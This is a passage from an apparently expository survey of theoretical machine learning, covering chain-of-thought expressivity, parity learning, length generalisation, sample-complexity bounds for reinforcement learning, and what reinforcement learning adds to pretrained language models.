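A chain of order log n tokens adds no computational power, because there are only polynomially many chains of that length and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. A transformer with a chain of polynomial length cannot solve problems outside P, because an ordinary computer can simulate each pass in polynomial time. The constructions idealise attention and slightly change how layers rescale their inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives another proof, in which a transformer evaluates a circuit with T gates using a chain of about T tokens.

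These theorems also apply to trained models whose chain of thought is removed. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. With a chain that recorded the running result, accuracy was 100% at every length. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance, with or without reinforcement learning beforehand. Meaningless filler tokens can't replace the chain, because a computation that ignores the chain's contents is still limited to a fixed number of passes. But the chain doesn't have to be readable to people or state the model's reasons truthfully.

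They repeated the test on competition mathematics with open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences had little effect. This is weaker evidence about computing power, since nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, and a model trained to answer after a chain may do badly without one for reasons unrelated to computing power.

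### External tools

How much a tool helps a model with limited memory depends on how much the tool can store. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, study models that read one token at a time and have a fixed number of bits of memory. A tool with finite memory and a fixed set of commands and replies adds little more than its own memory, because one could build the tool's states into the model. An unlimited tape, which the model reads and writes one cell at a time, lets such models carry out any algorithm. For example, a model without tools needs at least n bits of memory to check whether two n-bit strings are equal, while a single small model with a tape can do it for every n.

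*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) also concludes that an agent made of two transformers, a memory and some simple tools is Turing complete. Transformers that can write without limit could already compute anything computable in principle, so for them the memory and tools mostly improve efficiency. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model can read or change a file of any size using only a few tokens. It can therefore use some strategies that would not fit into its context as text.

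### Parity, which is easy to compute and hard to learn

None of these constructions shows that training would find the weights. The standard example is parity. Each input has n random bits, and the label is determined by whether the number of ones among k of them is odd. The learner does not know which k bits matter. The case k = 2 is the problem from the theory of wide networks, where the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

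Parity is in TC0, since a circuit only has to count, and learning it takes little data. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, so for 100-bit inputs, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough for Gaussian elimination to find the hidden set of bits.

Gradient descent has much more trouble learning parity. Nine of the ten relevant bits don't help predict the label, so a nearly correct guess at which bits matter does no better than a random one. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 bits from 100, and the average gradient is almost the same whichever of them is correct. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a model trained on such averaged gradients will fail, whatever its architecture. The theorem doesn't cover every use of gradients, and Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that stochastic gradient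 descent can learn parity in polynomial time in specially designed networks.

Training on intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. If the training data also include the parity of two of the relevant bits, the parity of two more, and then the parity of those two results, each step depends on only two earlier values. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 bits, and the right pair is easy to distinguish from the others.

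After learning with a chain of thought, a model may no longer need it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity with written steps and then keep its accuracy as training removes them in ever larger blocks. For k = 16 this takes four stages. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer model. In both cases the final model answers in one pass, though direct training would probably not have found it. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no such training can produce a one-pass model that solves the cup problem at every length.

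Parity is still hard to learn when all n bits matter, even though there is no hidden set of bits to search for. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin found that the loss is very steep around the weights that compute parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a good learning guarantee for this case with a chain of thought, and a much weaker one without.

### Longer inputs than in training

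*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) analyses an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks nearly the simplest. Its measure of simplicity penalises layers, large weights, numerical precision and attention that depends on the distance between far-apart positions. The paper proves that if a single algorithm of a restricted kind works at every length, the learner is also correct up to length n once n is large enough. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm first makes a mistake at some length, and once n/2 reaches the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

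A small programming language called C-RASP describes many of these algorithms. A program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and refer to nearby positions or to regularly spaced ones, such as every third position. To check brackets, a program counts the opening and closing ones and checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point and that the totals match. No C-RASP program computes parity, because the language cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones.

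The restricted algorithms also can't copy arbitrary strings. They can carry only a number of bits proportional to log n from the first half of an input of length n to the second. For a random string of 1,000 bits, that is a small multiple of 10 bits, which is too few to reproduce the string. A similar argument shows that these algorithms can't add long numbers.

The theory's predictions matched experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 formal languages from earlier work, they had found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other 4. The models generalised on the 13 and failed on the 4. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. Copying, for example, worked when no symbol occurred twice and was difficult otherwise. All of these tasks are in TC0, so circuit complexity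 alone would not have separated them. But the theorem assumes a perfect fit on every short input, and it doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be.

No general formula for that length can exist. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. One can write such a program to accept a string only if its letter counts solve a given polynomial equation. If a bound were computable, one could find out whether the equation has a whole-number solution by testing every string up to that length, but no algorithm can do this for all equations. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, training inputs of exponential length are enough, and in the worst case necessary. Shorter inputs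 can be enough in practice. The paper cites experiments in which models trained on 15-digit additions failed at 20 digits, while models trained on 30 digits could handle 60.

Chain of thought does not automatically extend to longer problems either. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, the chains covered by the C-RASP guarantee solve only problems in TC0. Imitating a Turing machine, for example, requires finding the latest visit to a tape cell, and this kind of lookup does not carry over to longer inputs.

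The proposed remedy is to give each cell its own label and have the model record only changes. The model can then work out a cell's value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. For example, if a cell started at 0 and the record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one back, the cell holds 1. With an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can generalise on any computable function. In practice, the gains were limited. Models trained on chains for lengths up to 30 handled parity at length 60 when the chain recorded changes. With labels alone, models tracked five objects over lists about 1.7 times as long as in training. Prompts with numbered steps also helped three open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

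### What follows for an agent

An agent that repairs software can write as much as its budget allows, run programs and try again. The TC0 theorem limits what the model can compute in each forward pass, but not what the agent can compute over the whole loop, so a proof that transformers cannot track state or follow a path does not show that the agent can't. Whether such a proof applies to the agent depends on how many tokens the proof assumes the model can write.

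The theorems suggest that a program should do long mechanical work. To follow a million rearrangements in text, a model would have to write at least a million tokens, which takes nearly three hours at 100 tokens a second. A ten-line script does it in about a second, and the script stays the same length however many rearrangements there are. The model then has to generalise only over the kinds of script it writes, because the computer handles the length of the input. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) found that state-space models, a type of recurrent network, generalised perfectly to longer inputs on several tasks after training on examples of tool use. The agent should pass the script the name of the data file instead of retyping the data, since accurate copying of a long string isn't guaranteed either.

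Retrying also helps when a test can reliably recognise success. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. But any fixed number of attempts without written work is still a shallow circuit, so retrying cannot raise accuracy above He and colleagues' ceiling. In the cups problem, checking an answer takes the same sequential work as finding it.

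Limits that apply to every computer also apply to the agent. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve only problems in P, which probably rules out solving many planning problems in the worst case. Some theorems about hallucination rely on questions that no program can answer. Within those limits, whether an agent solves a long task depends on whether it has learned when to write, what to record and when to run a program. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating expressivity results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

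## How much experience reinforcement learning needs from scratch

Through reinforcement learning, an agent can learn habits such as when to write and when to run a program. How many tries this takes depends largely on how hard the rewards are to find.

The standard hard case is a combination lock. The agent must enter H symbols, with A possibilities for each, and receives a reward only if all of them are correct. A random attempt succeeds with probability A^(−H). For 20 symbols with 10 possibilities each, random trial and error takes 10^20 attempts on average.

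Whether another strategy can do better depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the lock clicks after each correct symbol and jams after a wrong one until the next attempt. An agent that keeps a record can re-enter the symbols it knows to be correct and then try a new one. Each failed attempt rules out one wrong symbol at one position. With 9 wrong symbols at each of 20 positions, at most 180 attempts can fail, so the lock opens by attempt 181.

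If the lock is silent, no strategy helps much. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that trying about half of the A^H sequences gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy in any deterministic environment, and that every algorithm needs about that many tries in some environment. The clicking lock has about 20 states, one for each position, while the silent lock has a separate state for every sequence entered so far.

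### Optimism

The record-keeping strategy is an example of optimism under uncertainty. The agent treats each action it has rarely tried as if it were as good as the data allow. Trying the action then either earns the reward or produces data that lower the agent's estimate. In the clicking lock, the agent assumes that any untried symbol leads to the reward, so it goes to the nearest position where it has a symbol left to try.

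When outcomes are random, one try is not enough to rule an action out. Chi and colleagues describe an algorithm for this case called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode it estimates the transition probabilities from its records, then works backwards from the last step to compute

Q(s, a) = reward + estimated average value of the next state + bonus(s, a).

The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. It is large enough that, with high probability, Q is never below the true optimal value. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q. If the agent falls short of the optimum, some estimate along its path must have been too high, and an estimate can be far too high only where the bonus is still large. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries that action in that state, so the agent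 cannot keep falling far short of the optimum for long.

With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the best achievable worst-case regret over K episodes is of order √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors. UCBVI achieves this only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 10^16 for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. A later algorithm by Zihan Zhang and colleagues removed this condition. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a matching rate of SAH³/ε² episodes for finding a policy within ε of the best. In the same example, getting within 1 point of the best total on a scale of 0 to 100 takes about 10^10 episodes. The rate is polynomial, and 10^10 is far below the 10^100 possible sequences of actions, but it is still a lot of experience for a small problem.

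### Learning every state separately

A simulator that can start from any state removes the need to explore. The number of samples is then of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Chi and colleagues present proofs that this many samples are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. The model-based approach, which plans in an estimated copy of the environment, achieves the rate if it samples every action in every state equally often.

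Suppose a problem has a million states and 10 actions, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Values lie between 0 and 100, so the policy's value has to be within 1% of that range from the optimum. There are 10^7 state-action pairs, and each needs about 1/0.01³ = 10^6 samples, or 10^13 in total. A simulator running 1,000 steps a second would take more than 300 years to generate them.

The cube comes from the way errors add up. An estimate of the next state's value can be off by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ), and the errors accumulate over about 1/(1−γ) steps. Assuming the worst at every step gives a fourth power. But the total reward varies by at most 1/(1−γ), so the random variation cannot be at its largest at every step, and accounting for this reduces the fourth power to a cube. Plain Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values directly instead of estimating the transition probabilities,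 still needs the fourth power because it updates towards the highest of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average. In the example, it would need about 10^15 samples.

Faster simulators would not help for long, because each further yes-or-no fact in the description of a state doubles the number of samples needed. The method needs so many samples because it learns about every state separately. A software agent that learned this way could not apply what it learned about one file to another that differed by one comma. For large problems, people instead train agents using neural networks or other functions of the state, which carry what the agent learns over to similar states.

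### Good features are not enough

Suppose the agent has d features for each state-action pair, and the optimal value of each pair is a weighted sum of its features. In ordinary regression, the number of examples needed to find the weights grows only polynomially with d. This does not by itself show that the number of episodes needed in reinforcement learning also grows polynomially.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that this can fail if the weighted sum is only approximately right. Their environment is a binary tree in which each action goes left or right and a single leaf has a reward of 1. With 50 levels, there are about 560 trillion leaves. Each state has a random feature vector of length 1. In about 27,000 dimensions, all the vectors at one level can be nearly perpendicular, with the dot product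 of any two within 0.1 of zero. If the weights equal the rewarded leaf's vector, the predicted value is 1 for that leaf and within 0.1 of zero for every other leaf. The features can therefore represent the values well, but the agent does not know the weights. It learns almost nothing about the other leaves when it finds no reward at one, so it has to try about half of them.

The result holds even if the agent has a complete map of the tree, so the difficulty isn't exploration in the usual sense. It isn't prediction either, because a model that always predicts zero is almost perfect on randomly chosen leaves. The agent has to find the one leaf where that model is wrong. Almost any random choice of features gives the same result, so the features don't have to be contrived.

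A good representation of the policy doesn't help either. Suppose a single feature is +1 for left and −1 for right. The sign of one weight per level then specifies the optimal policy, so 49 bits are enough to describe it. About 370 labelled examples of correct moves would be enough for an error of 10%, according to the bound for models that make no training mistakes. Reinforcement learning still has to search the leaves, but the agent could copy the path if an expert demonstrated it once.

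Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2013 that if the weighted sum is exactly right and nothing is random, an agent has at most d suboptimal episodes, because each one adds an independent linear equation for the d weights. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that random rewards at the last step are enough to break this guarantee. In its construction, each state has a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular features, and one of them is best. The best action's advantage shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so by the last step it is exponentially small and hidden by the noise. Even with a simulator, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with either the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives the smaller total.

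One remedy, requiring the best action to be clearly better than the rest in every state, works with a simulator but not without one, as Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) show in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*. In their environment, one secret action is always best until the episode ends, by at least 1/24. Any other action has at least an even chance of ending the episode. The rewards for wrong actions do not depend on which action is the secret one, so the agent learns about the secret action only by choosing it by accident or by surviving to the last step. With 10,000 features there can be more than 10^15 actions, and in a 50-step episode the chance of reaching the last step through wrong actions is less than one in 500 trillion. An agent with a simulator would go straight to the last step, observe about 10,000 rewards and solve for the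 weights.

Few agents choose among 10^15 separate actions. But Weisz and Szepesvári (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, prove that without the clear margin, the experience needed can be exponential once the number of actions is of order d^(1/4) or √H, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, that is 10 actions for 10,000 features and 100 steps.

### Conditions that make learning possible

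Several further conditions rule out these examples:

- The rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. One step of value iteration then always produces a linear function, so the agent can fit values by regression, one step at a time. Chi Jin and colleagues proved that about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, whatever the number of states. For 100 features, 100 steps and ε = 1 that is 10^14, so a polynomial bound can still be far from practical.
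- The values of every policy, not just the optimal one, are exactly linear in the features, and the agent has a simulator.
- The best action is clearly better, and no policy has a shortfall concentrated in a few rare states.
- The best action is clearly better, and the features rarely take extreme values under any policy. Normally distributed features meet this requirement.

Bellman rank, which Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017, covers many such cases with one number. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate that gives the starting state the highest value and follows the corresponding policy. If the policy earns that much, the learner can stop, because the optimal value cannot be higher. Under the Bellman equation, an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. If the policy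 earns less than predicted, the candidate must violate this equation somewhere along the path. The learner then discards every candidate that violates the equation, on average, at that step.

The average violations at each step form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables. Every remaining candidate has a violation near zero in all the rows tested so far, but a candidate that fails has a large violation in the row for its own policy. That row must therefore be independent of the earlier ones, so the rank limits the number of failures.

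If a robot sees camera images of a building with 50 rooms and every image reveals which room it is in, the rank is at most 50, however many different images there are. In the binary tree, each leaf adds an independent row, so the rank is exponentially large. According to Du and colleagues, linear transitions and several classical control problems also have bounded rank. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes later extensions, of which the Bellman–Eluder dimension is the most general.

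A small rank is sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to get closer to a condition that is both. Let M̂ be the agent's current estimate of the environment, and let p be a distribution from which it draws its next policy π. The coefficient is

min over p, max over M, of E[ regret of π in M − κ · D(M(π), M̂(π)) ].

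Here M ranges over the possible environments, D measures how much the observations from running π would differ between M and M̂, and κ sets how much regret a unit of information offsets. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose p so that, in any environment where it would do badly, it would quickly notice that its estimate is wrong.

In the silent lock, M̂ can be an environment with no reward. Under any p, some sequence has probability at most A^(−H). If that sequence opens the lock, the agent loses nearly all the reward and almost never sees any difference from M̂. The coefficient therefore stays near 1 until κ is about A^H. Foster and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on regret in terms of the coefficient. These bounds are close to each other, except for a factor that depends on the size of the set of possible environments.

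### When computation is the obstacle

Both measures concern the amount of experience needed, not the computing time. The method based on Bellman rank must search through all the remaining candidates in each round, which may take far too long. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, give evidence that no algorithm can always avoid such long computation.

They study block MDPs, which, like the robot's building, have few hidden states and observations that each reveal the current state through an unknown decoding function. They construct a class of block MDPs in which exploration, the collection of data that would allow planning for any later reward, is computationally harder than the associated regression problem. Even an agent that could solve the regression problem instantly could not efficiently learn a good policy.

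The proof assumes that learning parities with noise is hard. Gaussian elimination works when all the labels are correct, but it fails when a fixed share of them are wrong, because adding equations compounds the errors. Nobody knows another efficient method, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the problem being hard.

This result is more informative than an ordinary hardness result because it compares reinforcement learning with regression. Neural networks usually predict well in practice, so a theorem that reinforcement learning is hard only because prediction is hard would have little relevance. But the class is constructed, and the theorem does not establish that typical environments contain anything like a noisy parity.

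### Why deep reinforcement learning often works anyway

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore largely at random instead of using optimism. They learn many games this way, although theory suggests they should fail. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property that separates the games these algorithms learn from those they don't. They took 155 deterministic environments (67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 grid puzzles), most of them shortened to between 10 and 200 steps, and listed every state of each, with tens of millions of states in some. They then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

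In 104 of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always taking the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of these, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon measures how difficult a problem is for reinforcement learning. Consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, averages the results and keeps the first action of the best sequence, then repeats this for the next step. With A available actions, doing this over T steps takes T²A^k·m steps of experience, which equals T²A^E with E = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest E for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The number 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, but it is a different quantity.

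For the combination lock, E is about as large as T, because random playouts almost never open it. If every correct symbol earns a point, E is close to 1, even if the agent receives all its points at the end, because a correct first symbol still raises the average score of the playouts by one point. A long delay before the reward therefore matters less than whether partial success earns a reward. A bug-fixing agent that starts from random commands and earns a reward only when all tests pass faces nearly the same problem as with a lock that gives no points for partial success, which is one reason developers start from a language model.

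For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions, E is at most 10.2. The resulting bound is about 180 million steps, compared with 10^25 for the worst case. PPO and DQN both took less than 1.5 million. Across all the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with PPO's results:

| Bound based on | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical error factor | Success or failure predicted correctly |
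|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Visiting every state at random | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Rewards within a planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The bound for optimistic exploration is close in size but hardly distinguishes easy games from hard ones, which is expected because PPO doesn't explore optimistically.

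The effective horizon predicted the effect of changing the rewards less well. When Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid puzzles, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did better for DQN, at 0.70. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete list of states, so it is easier to use for explaining results than for forecasting them.

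In a deterministic game the agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions, so the original analysis does not address generalisation. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), replaces the separate averages with regression on randomly collected playouts. This extends the argument to stochastic environments and to neural networks, provided that the regression generalises to new data from the same distribution, which is what bounds for supervised learning try to guarantee.

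### What the benchmarks measure

Laidlaw and colleagues could compare theorems with games because they wrote out the MDP for each game. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers seldom specify how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematics. In the usual Atari set-up, the software repeats each action for four frames, merges the last two frames into one image and gives the agent a stack of four of these images. The agent observes this stack rather than the full state, so the game is a POMDP. The software also usually clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1,000 from a reward of 1.

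Software libraries differ on some of these choices. By default, two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others do not, and Castro's experiments show that this choice can greatly change the results. Agents train on discounted rewards, but researchers report undiscounted scores. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value in training but counts in full in the score. A theorem about discounted value may therefore hold exactly while the reported score falls.

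Comparisons between algorithms are fragile too. Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, can change with the choice of games. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, finds that rankings with plenty of data need not hold with little. The proof uses a regret bound for linear features, proportional to

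d√K + √d·I·K,

where K is the number of episodes and I measures how badly the features can fail to represent the result of one step of value iteration. Compare 10 features that have I = 0.01 with 100 features that have no such error. After 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1,300 for the small set and 10,000 for the large one. After 100 million, it is about 3.3 million for the small set and 1 million for the large one. They cross at about 8 million episodes. Korkmaz found similar reversals in Atari experiments, where researchers had assumed that the best algorithm at 200 million frames was also the one to beat at 100,000 interactions.

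Castro proposes that researchers keep using Atari games, which are varied, well understood and not designed by the people who test algorithms on them. Researchers would state explicitly how the games correspond to the formalism, keep the games used for tuning separate from those used for evaluation, and study results game by game.

### Certificates for a trained policy

Bounds on the experience needed to learn are too loose to certify a particular agent. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, instead guarantee a minimum average reward for policies drawn at random from a distribution around the trained one. With T recorded episodes and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the guarantee is the measured average minus at most

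sqrt(τ(KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1−γ²))).

KL is again the divergence from the prior. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the environment's state barely depends on where it started. The data required grew as 1/(1−γ)⁴ in earlier bounds of this type, but grows roughly as 1/(1−γ) in this one. For γ = 0.99, these factors are 10^8 and 100.

For 1,000 episodes, γ = 0.99, a divergence of 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 if τ is 10, but 26 if τ is 1,000. Nobody knows τ for a realistic environment, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how long correlations between successive rewards last. If the estimate is too low, the certificate may be false. They try to avoid this by using the largest of several estimates.

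The experiments used four simulated robots. On one, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and generally tightened as training went on. The algorithm that maximises the certificate performed about as well as the standard one it builds on. It keeps the divergence small by moving the prior towards the current policy during training, so each new certificate requires fresh episodes that did not influence the prior.

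Testing a finished policy on fresh episodes is simpler than computing the PAC-Bayes bound. With 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 on the same scale and requires no estimate of the mixing time. But an algorithm can use the PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective.

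## What reinforcement learning can add to a pre-trained model

The lower bounds for learning from scratch apply to an agent that starts with no idea which actions are good, but a language model trained on millions of programs and proofs starts with much better guesses. How much reinforcement learning can add to such a model depends on how often the model already produces a good answer by chance, and theorems from 2025 and 2026 quantify this dependence.

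Most of this work is about training with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, makes the solutions with above-average rewards for that problem more likely and the others less likely. If every solution is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the problem has no effect on the weights. With 16 solutions per step, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts learns from it in only about 1.6% of steps.

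Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, π_ref. They then maximise

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The best policy for this objective, π*, gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. All correct answers to a prompt get the same multiplier, so π* keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. A response that the base model could never produce keeps a probability of zero.

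### Coverage and the number of samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to a response:

C = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. If β is 0.03, π* is almost always correct, so C is about a million, which is roughly how many attempts the base model needs to produce one correct answer. If β is 0.1, the penalty is strong enough that π* is correct only about 2% of the time, and C is about 22,000. In general, C cannot exceed exp(Rmax/β), where Rmax is the largest possible reward.

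Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of samples from the model of at least the order of

min(C, exp(Rmax/β)).

The only exception is an algorithm that requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses. The exact theorem is for rewards up to 1, and its second term is exp(1/(2β)). It requires about 1/β³ features, which is about 37,000 for β = 0.03.

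The proof uses one prompt with a single good response, which the base model gives a tiny probability. Each response y has a vector of features φ(y), and a policy with weights θ gives it a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)/β). The learner may sample from the policy with any θ, but the good response stays rare unless θ points close to one hidden direction. In thousands of dimensions a guessed direction almost never does, so searching for it takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features. The learner can instead sample from the base model, which takes about C draws to produce the good response.

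The theorem counts calls to a sampling oracle. The learner can see a response's features and request its reward only after the model has generated that response. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any other way of getting a good response, such as a textbook solution, a human demonstration or an answer from a stronger model. A single demonstration would remove the difficulty in the proof's hard case, as it would in the binary tree with good features.

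Rewards can be much scarcer than samples, for example when a person has to grade each answer. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of reward queries grows polynomially with the number of features and does not depend on C. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but queries their rewards only when their features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It soon runs out of new directions, then fits a linear reward model and uses it to filter further samples, accepting those with high predicted rewards more often. Each accepted response takes about C samples, so the dependence on C matches the lower bound.

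Simpler algorithms learn from whatever their current policy happens to generate, and they can need about C rewards as well as C samples.

In a further result, the work required depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token instead of a whole response. The result holds if the learner can restart from any partial response and the best policy's choice of each next token also has the linear form above. The ratio for a single token can be at most 2 while the ratio for a response of H tokens is 2^H, or about a million for 20 tokens. The result holds even if rewards come only at the end of the response. But it assumes that the features already encode how promising each next token is, which is much of what a learner would otherwise have to find out.

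### Why next-token training produces coverage

Pre-training minimises the next-token loss, or cross-entropy, and nothing in that objective mentions later reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. Let π_D be the distribution that generated the training data and π̂ the trained model. Their coverage profile is

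Cov_N = probability that π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

for a prompt and response drawn from the data. It is the share of responses that the model produces at least N times too rarely. A small Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The data must also contain good answers. If 10% of the answers in the data are correct and the model's profile at N/10 is 1%, best-of-N sampling falls short by about 10 percentage points.

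Cross-entropy determines the average logarithm of the same ratio, which a few extreme cases can dominate. Suppose one answer makes up 1 in 1,000 responses and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains that answer. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the answer a probability of zero, which makes the average infinite even though the model covers all but 0.1% of responses.

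The average also grows with length. A model that is 0.01 nats per token away from the true distribution is 10 nats away over 1,000 tokens. Cov_N is at most this total divided by (ln N − 1), but that bound only falls to 10% when N is about 10^44.

A better bound follows from the shape of the logarithmic loss. If a model gives a training response less than 1/N of its true probability, it loses at least ln N nats on that response compared with the true distribution. The trained model fits the training set at least as well as the true distribution does, so it must make up these losses on other examples. Its gains there are limited because its probabilities must add up to 1. The training set can therefore contain only a few badly covered responses, and fewer as N grows.

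This extends to new data if the share of badly covered responses generalises, whatever the size of the loss. In a linear model with d features trained on n examples, that share falls roughly as d/n, almost regardless of response length.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on a graph reasoning task. The models' divergence from the true distribution grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage hardly changed. Within a training run, divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of best-of-N success. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

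Developers cannot compute the profile directly for real text because nobody knows π_D. The paper proposes a tournament between checkpoints instead. A checkpoint's score is the largest fraction of held-out responses to which any single rival gives at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does, and developers choose the checkpoint with the lowest score. In the graph task, this method selected better checkpoints than choosing by divergence.

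The theorem assumes that the model fits the training data as well as any in its class, and that the class contains the true distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can get worse in proportion to length under plain stochastic gradient descent, and that rescaling the gradients removes this problem. They also point out that nobody knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-N sampling, to succeed.

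### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse the kind of update that developers use. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each. They also assume that training changes only the final layer, leaving the model's features fixed, and that some setting of that layer's weights scores each correct token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ.

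If the base model gives the correct response probability α, a version of policy gradient raises this to 1−ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, apart from logarithmic factors. For α = ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, that is 20,000. Outcome rewards, which score only the finished response, can therefore turn an occasional success into a reliable one at a reasonable cost.

Reinforcement learning struggles on prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly. Suppose the model does no better than random guessing on 5% of prompts and reasonably well on the rest. Reducing the average error to 10% takes few queries, but reducing it below 5% takes about k^N queries in the worst case. The paper proves a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm would not help.

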